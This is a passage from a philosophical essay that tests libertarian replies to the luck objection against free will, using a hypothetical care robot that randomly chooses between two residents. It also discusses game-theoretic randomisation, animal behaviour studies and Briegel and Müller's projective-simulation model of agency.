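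Christopher Franklin, a libertarian who tried in 2011 to answer each version of the luck objection, doubts that this question has much to do with control. He relies on Christopher Hitchcock's theory of explanation, on which a contrastive explanation has to tell the listener something new. Even if determinism is true, nobody can give such an explanation to a person who already knows everything about both alternatives. But an onlooker's knowledge can't reduce anyone's control over what they do. Mele's complaint, however, is that there is no explanatory fact to give any listener, no matter how little they know. Franklin replies that if this is all "luck" means, Mele still has to show that luck of this kind takes away control. That seems logically right, but the result of the ice-cream die also can't be explained by what the child wants, which suggests that at least some luck of this kind does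 take away control.

### Kane's two efforts

Robert Kane, another libertarian, tries to show that an agent can be responsible for either of two undetermined results. In his example, a businesswoman on her way to an important meeting sees a man who has just been mugged in an alley. She wants to help him, but she also wants to advance her career. In Kane's later version of the theory, she makes two efforts at once, one to decide to help and one to decide to go on to her meeting. Each effort interferes with the other, and nothing determines which will succeed. Whichever succeeds, she will have made a decision she was trying to make, for reasons she had.

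Kane supports this with a simpler case. An angry husband swings his arm down on a glass table, meaning to break it, but a chance event in his nerves makes it undetermined whether he will hit it hard enough. If the table breaks, he can't excuse himself by blaming chance, because he tried to break it and succeeded.

Engineers could give the robot the same structure. Two programs run side by side, one building up a score for going to Ana and the other for going to Ben. Random noise disturbs both scores, and the robot goes to the resident whose score reaches 100 first. If Ana's score rises somewhat faster on average, the robot might go to her seven times in ten. Either way, it completes something that one of its programs was working towards. This already makes it different from the child with the die, who was not trying to get pistachio.

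So a machine can easily satisfy the outward form of Kane's account, perhaps too easily. The robot with two scores goes to Ana with the same probability as the robot with one draw, so 1,000 replays of each would give about the same count. Kane can say that the noise in the new robot is an obstacle its programs overcome, whereas the old robot's draw simply selected a room. But chance still determines which program overcomes the noise first. The husband had only one aim, so his case doesn't show that someone with two opposed aims controls which one succeeds. It is also unclear whether pursuing the programs' targets counts as the robot's effort at all, because that depends on whose wants the targets are.

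Franklin also objects that if the businesswoman's effort is something she does, and it leaves open what she will decide, then she does everything she can and then has to wait to see what she decides. A basketball player is in the same position after releasing a shot.

### Putting the chance before the choice

Franklin's solution is to move the indeterminism to the point between the agent's reasons and her choice. In his theory, her beliefs and desires leave open what she will choose, but once she chooses, the act can follow reliably.

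Suppose a robot's software always selects Ana, but a bad wheel takes the robot to the wrong room three times in ten. The chance comes after the selection, so the wrong visits are failures. In the robot with weights, the chance comes before the selection, which is roughly where Franklin wants it, and the robot then reliably drives to the room its software selected.

Franklin uses the same idea against the replay argument. Van Inwagen supports the argument with the case of a politician's friend who knows a discreditable secret. The friend learns that he has a 43 per cent chance of revealing it and a 57 per cent chance of keeping quiet. It seems he can't promise to keep quiet, and van Inwagen thinks the best explanation is that he isn't able to keep quiet. Franklin points out that the friend is in an unusual position, because nothing he can do will change the odds. Most people could resolve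 in the morning to say nothing, and doing so might raise the chance of silence to 100 per cent.

A robot could be built with fixed weights or with weights its software can change on request. If Ana asks at dinner to be first tonight, the robot can honestly assure her that she will be only if it can accept her request and set her weight to 1 for the evening.

Franklin also thinks that Alice is able to lie and able to tell the truth. On his account, roughly, she is able to do each if there are plenty of possible situations, with the same laws and with Alice much as she is, in which she does it. Her ability would be in doubt if she used it and the result were still undetermined. By this standard the robot is able to go to either room, and it does so in the replays, going to one room in 700 of them and to the other in 300.

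He adds that it is unreasonable to require an agent to guarantee a free act in advance. If only an earlier free act could provide the guarantee, that act would need a still earlier one, and so on without end. Neither people nor robots have been acting forever, so the demand would make free acts impossible for both, whether or not determinism is true.

The robot satisfies Franklin's conditions about where the chance should be and what abilities require, but it is more doubtful that it satisfies his condition that the choice be something the agent does. In his theory, reasons cause a choice directly without determining it, whereas in the robot, a detector's click comes in between and determines what the software selects. If we count the click as something that happens to the robot, the robot only made a determined response to a chance event, not an undetermined choice. To count the click as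 part of the robot's choosing, we need a better reason than that the detector is inside the casing. Briegel and Müller offer one, based on how a machine's past learning shapes what its random steps can do.

### Do free acts have probabilities?

Most critics of the replay argument accept the probabilities and deny that they rule out freedom. In *Free Acts and Chance*, Buchak attacks an earlier step, van Inwagen's claim that as the replays continue, the proportion in which Alice lies will almost certainly settle on some value. He evidently relies on the law of large numbers, the theorem that the proportion of heads in a long run of coin tosses approaches the coin's probability of heads. But the theorem applies only if each trial has the same definite probability, and the argument was meant to show that Alice's act has such a probability.

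Buchak describes a series in which the proportion never settles. In a version with the robot, it goes to Ana in the first replay, to Ben in the next 9, to Ana in the next 90, to Ben in the next 900, and so on. Ana's share is 10 per cent after 10 replays, 91 per cent after 100, 9.1 per cent after 1,000 and 90.9 per cent after 10,000. Nothing in the story about God rules out such a series, or even makes it unlikely. So someone who thinks an act with a definite probability can't be free may still believe in free acts, provided those acts have no definite probability.

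Buchak's reply may work for Alice, but not for the care robot. The 0.7 is written into the robot's software and built into its mirror, so the law of large numbers applies to it without circularity. Buchak also discusses a case in which Alice's act has a definite probability given what another agent, Mary, freely does. People who think probability rules out freedom will presumably say that Alice isn't free once Mary has acted. The robot's case looks the same, since its visit has a probability of 0.7 given that Ana and Ben press their buttons. A machine could use Buchak's reply only if no probability applied to its behaviour, and a stochastic policy by definition assigns probabilities to actions. Even then, the reply wouldn't answer Mele, whose two evenings raise the same question without probabilities.

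Pruss (2022) criticises the use of the replays as evidence against the agent's control. He argues that any result other than a settled proportion would either count against control or be neutral. The possible results of a test can't all count against the same hypothesis, so he concludes that a settled proportion must be neutral or even count in favour of control. This seems a fair point against anyone who treats the replays as an experiment. But we know the robot's proportion beforehand, and the replays only illustrate that its state at nine o'clock left both visits possible, which Pruss's criticism doesn't affect.

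### Agent causation

The last reply is that the agent settles which way an undetermined choice goes. On most theories, events such as Alice's remembering a promise cause her to act. According to agent causation, Alice herself causes her choice, and no list of events in her brain could replace her in the explanation. If so, a choice need not be an accident even when nothing that happened before determined it.

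Van Inwagen designed the replay argument to show that appealing to agent causation doesn't remove the problem of chance. God can replay an agent-caused decision too, and if Alice lies in 30 per cent of the replays, the next one looks just as chancy. A defender can answer that Alice settled the outcome each time. Bernáth and Tőzsér (2020), in *Rolling back the Rollback Argument*, think this answer is hard to reconcile with accepting the 30 per cent probability. We should believe in such underlying probabilities only if they help explain what happens, and if Alice's own control eliminates chance, it is hard to see what is left for them to explain.

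If quantum mechanics gives a photon a 0.7 chance of going through the mirror, an agent who pushed it one way or the other would also seem to break a law of physics. Masi replies that a probability law fixes how often results occur but not their order, so an agent might choose the order without changing the statistics. For example, seven visits to Ana and three to Ben can be arranged over ten evenings in 120 ways, all with the same proportions. He illustrates this with a computer simulation in which choosing the order of random outcomes steers a particle to a target.

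This works only if nobody checks the record closely. The 0.7 applies to every photon, including the ones the robot uses on evenings when Ben is in pain. Suppose an agent in the machine always put Ben first on those evenings and gave Ana enough of the others to keep the total right. An engineer who sorted the log by Ben's condition would find that the mirror's results departed from 0.7 on his bad evenings. To avoid detection, the agent would have to choose without regard to how Ben was feeling, so it could not favor him because he was in pain.

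Masi (2023) argues in *Quantum Indeterminism, Free Will, and Self-Causation* that nothing in the scientific idea of randomness implies a lack of purpose. An encrypted picture looks like noise, but somebody made it deliberately and a key will recover it. This is a good reason not to judge by appearances. But encryption follows a rule, and on the standard reading of quantum mechanics, no key turns detector clicks into a message.

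It is hard to say what would give a machine agent causation. An engineer can list the records, the weights, the photon, the click and the motors, and the list seems to leave nothing for the robot itself to add. A neuroscientist who knew enough might say the same about Alice, so this doesn't show that people have a power that machines lack. But it does mean that adding a photon to a robot gives us no reason to think the robot has gained agent causation.

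### What does the indeterminism add?

Even if one of these replies succeeds and an undetermined act can be fully under an agent's control, libertarians would still have to explain why the indeterminism was worth having. In 2025, Henry Potter and Kevin Mitchell defended libertarian free will against the charge that chance reduces control. *The Disutility of Indeterminism*, a commentary on their defense, argues that living agents have real causal powers but that indeterminism cannot make their use of those powers any more up to them.

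Two copies of the care robot's second design could have the same records and wants, but one could use a seeded generator and the other a photon. In both, reversing the ranking moves about 600 first visits in every 1,000 from Ana to Ben. The only difference is that with the photon, either room remains possible until a detector clicks. Franklin thinks this matters because without it an agent has no opportunity to use its abilities in any way other than it does. The reply is that the robot can do nothing to take that opportunity, since it can favour a room only by changing the weights, and the seeded copy can do that too.

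## Can an agent use randomness for its own ends?

Randomness can help an agent, even though the draw weakened the connection between the care robot's wants and each of its visits. People toss coins to stop an opponent guessing their next move, and engineers add noise to learning programs to help them learn more. Some philosophers and scientists also give chance a part in ordinary decisions, at an early stage when the agent can still reject what it produces.

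### Random options and a test

In his 1884 lecture *The Dilemma of Determinism*, William James blamed the appeal of determinism on an "antipathy to the idea of chance". He asked his audience to imagine two worlds, one where he walks home along Divinity Avenue and one where he takes Oxford Street. A determinist has to say that one of these worlds is impossible, but nobody could tell which by looking at them.

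James also had an account of how an agent might use chance. In *Doyle's Two-Stage Approach to Free Will*, Edwards identifies two sources of possibilities in James's account, chance encounters with the world and chance events inside the person. The person then selects from these possibilities, and philosophers call this a two-stage model. Information Philosopher, a website run by the astrophysicist Robert Doyle, lists about ten later thinkers, including the mathematician Henri Poincaré and the philosopher Karl Popper, who arrived at similar models, mostly independently. In Doyle's own version, the selection is "adequately determined", meaning roughly that it follows reliably from the agent's reasons even if physics is not strictly deterministic.

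In *On Giving Libertarians What They Say They Want* (1978), Daniel Dennett, who was not a libertarian, tried to build what libertarians were asking for. He began with a device that has a Yes button, a No button, a Yes pedal and a No pedal. Once a minute, radioactive decay determines whether a screen tells the user to answer with the buttons or the pedals. The user wants a reward for correct answers to questions such as whether fish swim or whether Texas is bigger than Rhode Island. Her movements are undetermined, so nobody can predict whether she will use her finger or her foot, but her actions still make sense, and anyone who knows what she wants can predict her answers.

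Dennett called this a cheap trick, because the chance is in the device, not in her. In his next example, the chance is inside the agent. A shopper wants a can of tomato soup and faces several hundred identical cans, and a random event in his brain determines which one he reaches for. This still doesn't help a libertarian, who wants to be free to choose between buying the soup and stealing it. By the definition in *Libertarianism*, a free decision needs indeterminism that is relevant to the agent's involvement in it, and the choice of can doesn't seem to meet that condition.

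Dennett's third attempt places chance in the deliberation itself. Jones has a week to choose between jobs at Chicago and Swarthmore. She thinks of considerations A to F and accepts Swarthmore based on them. After she has telephoned, she thinks of G and realises that it would have made her choose Chicago. If chance partly determines which considerations occur to her, then even someone who knew all her beliefs and desires could not have predicted her decision, though she made it for good reasons. Doyle complains, in Information Philosopher's *What if Libertarians Had Accepted What Dan Dennett Gave Them in 1978?*, that most libertarians ignored this proposal. Dennett himself had serious reservations about it.

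### A program that generates and tests

Programmers often use the same structure, which they call generate and test. Suppose the care robot has ten stored plans for an evening when Ana and Ben call at the same time. One plan is to go to Ana first, another is to go to Ben first, and a third is to talk to Ben over the intercom while driving to Ana. The robot has a rule for scoring the plans but no time to score all ten, so a random process picks three of them, the software scores those three, and the robot carries out the best one.

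The top plan is a candidate on 30 per cent of evenings, and the robot carries it out whenever it is. The robot carries out one of its top three plans on about 71 per cent of evenings. It never carries out either of the two worst, because any set of three candidates contains a better plan.

This robot's wants influence its actions more than they did when they only set the weights of a draw. If the same three candidates come up but the ranking has changed, the robot may carry out a different plan. This holds even if a photon supplies the candidates, because the robot ranks them only after the detectors have clicked.

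Critics can still apply the old dilemma to the second stage. If the scoring is deterministic, the outcome is settled once the candidate plans have been generated. Over 1,000 replays, the robot would carry out its top plan about 300 times, and those replays would differ from the other 700 only in which plans came up. If the scoring is partly random, the robot is making another weighted draw and has no more control than before. Either way, it never has open alternatives and control over them at the same moment.

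The usual defence is that it doesn't need both at once. The neurobiologist Björn Brembs calls the first stage "free" and the second "willed". In *Towards a scientific concept of free will as a biological trait* (2010), he says that our reasons and character determine the will adequately but do not *pre*determine it, because the options did not exist until the first stage produced them. Jones's decision was therefore not already fixed when she was born, which matters to libertarians. But she had no more say over whether G occurred to her on Tuesday or on Thursday than the shopper had over his can, and G would have changed her career.

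Random generation followed by selection also occurs where nobody is choosing anything. Edwards describes how the body produces about a billion new immune cells called B cells each day, each making a different antibody. Enzymes cut and shuffle the relevant genes almost at random, since no cell can detect a microbe's shape and build an antibody to fit it. Cells whose antibodies bind to a microbe then multiply. Edwards offers this as a model for the brain, and admits that it raises the question of "who" is doing the choosing. An immune system generates and selects very well without choosing anything, so doing the same is not enough to show that a machine chooses.

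### Being unpredictable on purpose

In the game of matching pennies, two players each show a coin at the same time. The first player wins 1 from the second if the coins match and loses 1 to her if they differ. Suppose the second player shows heads with probability p, and her opponent has watched her long enough to know p but can't predict which side she will show in any given round.

If the opponent shows heads, the coins match with probability p, and she loses p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average. If he shows tails, she loses 1 − 2p on average. He will pick the better option for him, so her average loss is |2p − 1|, which is zero only when p = 0.5. A player who always shows heads loses every round, and a player with the care robot's weights, 0.7 and 0.3, loses an average of 0.4 a round, or about 40 over 100 rounds.

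Game theorists call a plan to choose at random among actions a mixed strategy. Thomas Icard's *Why Be Random?* gives the example of a penalty kick, in which the goalkeeper wants to dive the way the kicker shoots and the kicker wants to shoot the other way. A clever goalkeeper can follow any reasoning that leads the kicker to shoot left, and dive left too, but can't predict a random choice this way.

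Tossing a fair coin is safe, but it isn't always best. If the opponent shows heads with probability q and the second player shows heads with probability p, she gains −(2p − 1)(2q − 1) a round on average. When q is 0.6, tossing a fair coin gains her nothing and always showing tails gains her 0.2. The formula is a straight line in p, so whatever she believes q to be, either always showing heads or always showing tails does at least as well as any mixture of the two. The same argument applies to any decision in which the agent can give each possible state of the world a probability and its choice doesn't affect that state. Followers of Bayesian decision theory, who hold that agents should do whatever has the highest expected value given their probabilities, conclude that nobody ever strictly needs to randomise.

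Icard thinks there are two good reasons to randomize anyway. The first is that an agent has limited time to think. The kicker has a fraction of a second to choose and no reliable estimate of q, but a random strategy guarantees him an even chance of wrong-footing the goalkeeper. If the best option an agent has found by the time it must act involves a random draw, it should take that option.

The other reason is limited memory, which is also why a random draw helped the care robot divide its visits. Suppose an observer has to guess whether a coin lands heads 99 per cent of the time or 90 per cent, and can remember only its current guess. Without randomness, its best rule is to guess 99 until the first tail and 90 from then on. But the 99 per cent coin also lands tails eventually, so the observer ends up guessing 90 for either coin. It is right about 68 per cent of the time after 100 tosses,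 and does little better than chance after 500. If it instead returns to guessing 99 after about 3 in every 100 heads, chosen at random, it is right about 77 per cent of the time, however long the tosses go on.

### Exploration and ties

Chance has another use in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. Suppose the robot can reach Ana by the east corridor, which takes 60 seconds, or by the west corridor, which normally takes 40. It has tried the west only once, when a laundry trolley was in the way and the trip took 90 seconds. If the robot always takes the corridor with the better average so far, it will keep using the east and never learn that the west is normally faster.

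A robot that takes the other corridor on a random one trip in ten will, on average, have made two more trips by the west corridor after 20 trips. Its average time for the west corridor is then about 57 seconds, so it switches to that corridor by default and saves 20 seconds on most trips from then on. The robot expected each exploratory trip to be slower, but it still benefited from making them. Chance isn't essential, because trying the west corridor on every tenth trip would work just as well, unless the trolley also came round every tenth trip. The robot would have to keep count to follow that schedule.

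Chance is even less essential for breaking ties. If the robot ranks Ana and Ben exactly equal, it can toss a coin or go to whoever has the lower room number, and decision theory permits either. But Icard cites experiments in which people were reluctant to leave a choice to a chance device when the outcomes were serious and morally charged, even if they judged the options to be on a par. On the other hand, a coin toss often seems fairer than a judgement because its result doesn't depend on anyone's motives. If a coin toss sends the robot to Ben, Ana can't accuse it of liking Ben more.

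### Insects and pigeons

Predators can exploit predictable behavior. Brembs describes the tentacled snake, which hunts fish that bend into a C shape and dart away from any sudden pressure in the water. The snake twitches part of its body on one side of the fish, and the fish darts away, into the snake's mouth on the other side.

In *Cockroaches Keep Predators Guessing by Using Preferred Escape Trajectories* (2008), Domenici, Booth and colleagues startled five cockroaches with puffs of air, 75 to 93 times each, and filmed 431 escapes. The runs clustered around four directions, roughly 90, 120, 150 and 180 degrees from the source of the wind, where 180 means directly away. The pattern was less clear in one of the five. Another 86 cockroaches, startled once each, showed much the same clusters. The angle of the wind affected which directions were likely, but a predator that knew all this would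 often still have to guess.

It is less certain whether the four directions evolved to make escapes unpredictable to predators. *Multiple preferred escape trajectories are explained by a geometric model* attributes such patterns to how the prey turns and where the predator's attack ends. If several escape directions are good for geometrical reasons, an animal could use them all without benefiting from unpredictability. Domenici and colleagues say the neural mechanism is completely unknown.

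In *Order in Spontaneous Behavior*, Maye, Hsieh and colleagues (2007) glued each fruit fly to a small copper hook and measured its attempts to turn during 30 minutes of flight on the spot. Thirteen flies saw only a blank white wall. Two other groups of thirteen saw either a single stripe or an even pattern, which moved when they tried to turn. The flies facing the blank wall kept turning left and right even though nothing in view had changed.

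Simple noise in the brain would have spaced these turns like the clicks of a Geiger counter near a steady source. In all three groups, long gaps were more common than such noise would produce. Noise whose rate goes up and down at random can also produce long gaps, so Maye and colleagues shuffled the order of each fly's gaps. The shuffled sequences rarely reproduced the structure of the original, which means the timing of a turn depended partly on earlier ones. Forecasts also improved when the researchers allowed for nonlinear rules, in which effects are not proportional to their causes. They concluded that circuits in the fly's brain generate the variation and are unstable enough to magnify tiny differences.

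A rule with no chance in it can produce results that are hard to predict. For example, one rule multiplies a number between 0 and 1 by one minus itself, multiplies the result by four, and repeats the process with the new number. The eighth result is about 0.45 if the starting number is 0.300, and about 0.72 if it is 0.301. Maye and colleagues call the flies' behaviour indeterministic, meaning that nobody could predict it exactly, but they stress that the processes behind it may well be deterministic.

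The blank wall also makes a fly's behaviour look more spontaneous than it normally is. In *Discriminating External and Internal Causes for Heading Changes in Freely Flying Drosophila*, Censi, Straw and colleagues (2013) found that a single feature of what the flies saw was enough to explain 93 per cent of their turning decisions in free flight.

These experiments don't show whether quantum events matter. Brembs says that they must contribute something, since quantum fluctuations occur everywhere, but that nobody has the data to say how much. Unpredictable behaviour can't settle the question. *Information Driven Self-Organization of Complex Robotic Behaviors* describes robots whose behaviour varied even though their control system was entirely deterministic, and an observer could not identify the source of the variation there either.

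The animal experiments are more informative about policies. In 1967 the geneticist Seymour Benzer put flies in a tube with a light at the far end, and some ran to it while others didn't. When he separated the two groups and tested them again, each split in the same proportions as before. Each fly seemed to have some probability of running, much as the robot has a probability of going to Ana. Steymans, Pujol-Lereis and colleagues later found, in *Collective action or individual choice* (2021), that lasting differences between flies also play a part. Training can change the probabilities. Brembs reports that flies heated whenever they turned left learned to turn left less, and that flies punished for approaching one of two odours later avoided it more often, though no fly avoided it every time.

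Pigeons have switched from a fixed rule to nearly random pecking. In a 1993 experiment that Icard describes, they pecked a left or a right key, and were more likely to get food the more evenly they used all the possible sequences of a given length. For single pecks, the best rule is to alternate, and the pigeons learned it. For pairs, it is to repeat left, left, right, right, and they learned that too. For triples, it is to repeat left, left, left, right, left, right, right, right, which no pigeon learned. Instead, almost all of them pecked in sequences that were statistically indistinguishable from coin tosses, which is the best available strategy for an animal that can't remember the eight-peck rule.

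### Choosing the policy but not the result

The player who adopts p = 0.5 has a good reason to do so. If the coin then comes up tails, she has no reason to show tails rather than heads. So the policy can be her choice even though the particular result isn't. The same seems true of the robot's exploratory trips, if we grant that the robot adopted the policy of making them.

Overruling the coin can make her predictable. Suppose she does so whenever it would give her a third tail in a row, because three tails don't feel random. She is then certain to show heads after every two tails, and an observant opponent will win all those rounds. People make the same mistake when researchers ask them to produce random sequences: they include too few long runs, though Icard reports that they do much better when playing an opponent for money. The strategy protects her only if her wants don't influence the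 individual results, so in choosing it she also chose not to control them.

A steady frequency of heads doesn't threaten her freedom either. In *Does Quantum Mechanics allow for Free Will?*, the philosopher Philip Goff argues that if physics gives him a 90 per cent chance of watering his plant, about 900,000 of a million exact duplicates of him would water theirs. He concludes that fixed probabilities constrain an agent as much as deterministic laws do, at least if free will requires that nothing but the agent settle what the agent does. But about 500,000 of a million duplicates of our player would get heads, which is the frequency each of them was aiming for. The frequency would count against her freedom only if something other than her reasons had set it.

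In two kinds of case, we need to qualify the claim that the result isn't the agent's. The generate-and-test robot rejects two plans for every one it carries out. Its ranking explains why it chose that plan over the ones it rejected, but not why it didn't choose a better one that never came up. Likewise, Jones chose Swarthmore over Chicago for reasons A to F, and chance did not determine how she weighed them.

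In the other kind of case, the agent acts after the draw. A man finds a wallet and tosses a coin to decide whether to keep it. It lands heads, so he keeps the wallet. He didn't choose heads, but he is still responsible for the theft because he made it an option and could have handed the wallet in after the toss. The care robot has no chance to reconsider between the click and the drive to Ana's room. Engineers could give it one by adding a check that overrules the draw when, say, Ben has chest pain. When the check lets a visit to Ana go ahead, the visit depends a little more on the robot's ranking than on the photon.

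An agent that follows a random policy may not have chosen that policy. A cockroach didn't choose to have four escape directions, the pigeons learned to peck at random because an experimenter rewarded them with grain, and the robot's engineer wrote its weights. The player of matching pennies has a better claim to have chosen hers, because she can work out |2p − 1| for herself and would change her strategy if the stakes or the opponent changed. But the old dilemma also applies to how she came to adopt the policy, and letting a die select it wouldn't make it any more hers.

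## Can chance be part of how a machine decides?

The care robot's software calculates a probability for each resident, and a separate draw then selects one. Hans Briegel, a physicist at Innsbruck, has proposed a design called projective simulation, in which chance operates throughout the machine's memory rather than in a final draw. He and the philosopher Thomas Müller have used it to argue that an undetermined act can be an agent's own. Theirs is the most developed argument of this kind that applies to machines.

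### A random walk through memory

In projective simulation, an agent's memory is a network of clips, which are short fragments of experience. In the simplest case, a clip holds one thing the agent has sensed or one action it remembers. When the agent senses something, the matching clip becomes active. That clip activates one of its neighbours at random, the neighbour activates another, and so on until an action clip becomes active and the agent carries out the action. Briegel and Müller compare this to how a person's thoughts drift from a child's birthday party to a guest who broke his leg, then to the guest's parents and their jobs on Wall Street, and then to pensions.

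Each link between clips has a weight, written h. Briegel and De las Cuevas (2011), in *Projective simulation for artificial intelligence*, set the probability of moving from clip c to clip c′ equal to the weight of that link divided by the total weight of all the links leading out of c:

p(c′ | c) = h(c, c′) / Σ h(c, c″).

The agent learns by changing the weights. In the simplest version, percepts link directly to actions, every weight starts at 1, and each weight changes after every action by the rule

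new h = h − γ(h − 1) + λ.

Here λ is the reward, which the experimenter defines and which applies only to the link the agent has just used. The forgetting rate γ, between 0 and 1, pulls every weight back towards 1.

Suppose a new care robot has one clip for "both calling", with links to "go to Ana" and "go to Ben". Each link has weight 1, so each visit has a probability of 0.5. When the robot goes to Ana, a nurse gives a reward of 1, which is added to the weight of Ana's link. Visits to Ben bring no reward, and the weights do not decay. The probability of going to Ana rises to 2/3 after one rewarded visit, 3/4 after two and 4/5 after three. With one visit each evening, the robot needs an average of about 4.83 evenings (2 + 3/2 + 4/3) to collect three rewards.

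With γ at 0.1, three rewards in a row bring Ana's probability to 0.79, hardly different from the result without forgetting. Over many evenings, though, it levels off at about 0.91, because the robot comes to forget as fast as it learns. Forgetting is useful when circumstances change. Briegel and De las Cuevas simulated a guard robot that has to block whichever door an attacker will try next. The attacker shows an arrow before each move, and the robot must learn what the arrows mean. Averaged over 1,000 simulated robots, those that forgot nothing eventually blocked nearly every attempt, while forgetful ones levelled off lower. When the attacker reversed the meaning of the arrows after 250 moves, the forgetful robots adapted faster.

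The design can also give the robot time to reconsider. A tag on each link records whether the action earned a reward the last time. If the walk reaches an action without a good tag, the robot waits and the walk restarts from the percept. With up to R walks, the probability of a rewarded action rises from p to 1 − (1 − p)^R. A robot with a 4/5 probability of choosing Ana on each walk will go to her with probability 0.96 if it can take two walks.

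### Options the agent never experienced

Clips can link to similar clips as well as to actions. Briegel and De las Cuevas trained the guard robot on red arrows and then showed it blue ones. The robot learned the blue arrows faster when each was linked to the red arrow of the same shape, because a walk could go from blue to red and then to the move the robot had already learned. When these links were very strong, the robot did worse, because it could be "busy with itself", with the walk going back and forth between red and blue for so long that the attacker got through.

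Memory can also produce new clips. In another version of the game, the guard robot has one motor for moving left and right and another for moving up and down, and it has never run both at once. The attacker starts moving diagonally, up and to the right. The robot earns a reward of 1 for going either right or up, and would earn 4 for going diagonally. With its existing clips, it would go right about half the time and up the other half. Once the links to "right" and "up" have both passed a certain weight, the program merges the two clips into a new one that runs both motors. The new link's weight is the sum of the old ones, so if those are 5 each, the new link has weight 10 and a probability of 1/2. The first diagonal move earns 4, which raises the new clip's probability to 14/24, or about 0.58.

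The robot has now done something it had never done before. Briegel emphasized this in *On machine creativity and the notion of free will* (2011), pointing out that fictitious experience, created inside the agent's memory, can guide its real actions. But the programmers' rules fix which clips can merge ("left" and "right" can't, for example), so someone with enough patience could list in advance every move the guard robot might invent.

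Chance also plays a smaller part in this demonstration than it seems to. The program merges the clips when their links are strong enough, without a random draw. The random walk keeps the robot trying both "right" and "up" until both links are strong, but a robot that alternated between them would also have strengthened both. Briegel and De las Cuevas also describe a version in which clips can merge at any time, with a probability that depends on how often each one becomes active.

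### Three answers to the replay argument

According to the replay argument, if reruns of the same evening end differently, the robot's visit was a matter of chance and not up to the robot. Briegel and Müller agree that an agent with this kind of memory could act differently in different replays, but they deny that this makes its act just something that happened to it.

Their main answer is that the argument leaves out the agent by treating the evening as a single step from "both calling" to "go to Ana". The robot goes through many steps between the two. Each one follows a link whose weight reflects what the robot did before and what resulted, and the outcome changes the weights for next time. The individual steps are random, but they are part of the continuing history of something with an inner structure.

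Briegel and Müller also argue that the robot's behaviour makes sense in light of that history. If going to Ana has earned rewards, the robot mostly goes to Ana. If only one action earns any reward, it will eventually take that action almost every time, and if nothing depends on the choice, its behaviour may stay random. They point out that living cells also get reliable results from random events. The building blocks of proteins move around a cell at random, yet the cell makes proteins very efficiently.

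Finally, they say that a real agent is an open system, so we can't assume that a rerun would have the same circumstances. For example, a cosmic ray might hit the robot in one replay and change its weights. They don't want to rely on this answer alone, which seems wise. God restores the whole universe at the start of each replay, so a cosmic ray that arrives in only some replays is just another chance event that the robot doesn't control.

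### One coin or many steps?

Briegel and Müller contrast their agent with one that calculates its odds and then tosses a coin. The care robot with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 is an agent of the second kind. Briegel and Müller agree there is "something fishy" about attributing the result of the toss to such an agent, unless the toss only broke a tie. In projective simulation, they say, the random steps are how the agent remembers and decides, so nothing corresponds to the coin.

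They consider the obvious objection that anyone who knows the probability of each step can multiply them. Suppose "both calling" leads to the clip "Ana's falls" with probability 0.75 and to "Ben's panic" with probability 0.25. "Ana's falls" leads to Ana with probability 0.9, and "Ben's panic" leads to her with probability 0.1. The robot then goes to Ana with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. Over 1,000 replays, it would visit her about as often as the robot with the single draw.

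Briegel and Müller accept this for the simplest agents, and Briegel and De las Cuevas had already conceded in a note that one could summarise the whole simulation as a rule for the agent's policy. They reply that this summary describes the agent from outside. Nothing inside the agent goes from percept to action in a single random step, and the 0.7 comes from what the agent has learned.

They are right that the steps matter for learning. When the robot reaches Ana and earns a reward, the links on the route it took get stronger, whether that route went through "Ana's falls" or "Ben's panic". Two visits that look the same to Ana can therefore leave the robot with different habits, which can't happen in a robot with only one weight for each resident.

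It is less clear that spreading the chance over several steps makes the choice any more the robot's own. An engineer could draw one number between 0 and 1 when the buttons are pressed and use it to set the whole route:

| Number drawn | Route | Destination |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.675 | Ana's falls | Ana |
| 0.675 to 0.7 | Ben's panic | Ana |
| 0.7 to 0.775 | Ana's falls | Ben |
| above 0.775 | Ben's panic | Ben |

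This robot would visit the same clips equally often and learn from the same rewards, even though a single toss at the start had settled everything. It is hard to see how a second toss would make the robot's choice its own if it wasn't already. So Briegel and Müller's case has to depend on the route through memory and the history behind it, not on the number of random events along the way.

The route also doesn't provide the contrastive explanation that Mele asks for. Briegel and Müller say that nothing explains why the walk took one step rather than another. On a night when it goes to "Ben's panic", we can say that this step had a probability of 0.25, but not why it happened.

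### The cat and the keyboard

Müller and Briegel (2018), in *A Stochastic Process Model for Free Agency under Indeterminism*, develop their answer with the example of a cat sitting on the floor while her owner types at a sunny desk. The sight activates her memory of the desk's warmth. She then either jumps up or remembers getting her owner's attention by disturbing him. From that memory, she either jumps up or remembers him brushing her off the desk. From this last memory, she either walks away or returns to the memory of the warm desk. Each alternative has a probability of 1/2.

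On each round, the cat jumps immediately with probability 1/2 and jumps after remembering the attention with probability 1/4. With probability 1/8 she then remembers the brushing-off and walks away, and with the remaining 1/8 she is back where she started. Jumping is therefore six times as likely as walking away on each round, so overall she jumps with probability 6/7 and walks away with probability 1/7. Walking away takes longer, about 4.4 steps on average compared with 2.8 for jumping.

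Müller and Briegel use these timings against Mele's version of the luck objection, in which two worlds share exactly the same past up to the moment of decision. The cat doesn't fit that description because, while she is remembering the warm desk, her alternative to jumping is to go on considering. She can walk away only after she has remembered how her owner brushed her off, and that memory would explain why she did.

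This is a good reason not to picture every decision as a choice between two actions. But it only moves the luck earlier, and Müller and Briegel acknowledge that the shared past may lie "a little while back". When the cat remembers the warm desk, nothing explains why she jumps at once on Monday and keeps considering on Tuesday. Similarly, chance determined whether consideration G would occur to Dennett's Jones before she telephoned Swarthmore.

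Jones could weigh the considerations that did occur to her, whereas the cat in this model acts on whichever memory is active when the walk leaves the network, without comparing it with the others. Briegel and De las Cuevas describe their random walk as more primitive than planning because it involves no averaging or optimising over the clips. The tags that let an agent try again add a simple test, but the robot that scores three candidate plans and carries out the best one has a much fuller kind of selection.

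### Where the history comes from

Briegel and Müller rely heavily on the agent's history to explain why its random steps are its own. But chance also shapes that history. Suppose the nurse gives a reward of 1 for every visit, whoever it is to, and many identical new robots start work in identical homes. Each robot's first choice is a fair toss, and every visit makes another to the same person more likely. After three evenings, a robot is equally likely to have gone to Ana zero, one, two or three times. So a quarter of the robots have a 4/5 probability of going to Ana next, and another quarter have a probability of only 1/5.

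The robots had the same design, residents and nurse, so only luck explains why they had the different histories that gave them different habits. This would probably not trouble Briegel and Müller, who hold that even a completely random choice between vanilla and chocolate is still the agent's and contributes to what the agent becomes. Accidents shape people's characters too, and a compatibilist may be content that each robot now acts on the habits it has. But indeterminism does not give the robot control over which habits it forms, because it had no more control over the early tosses that formed them than over the later ones.

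### Free robots or a precondition of free will?

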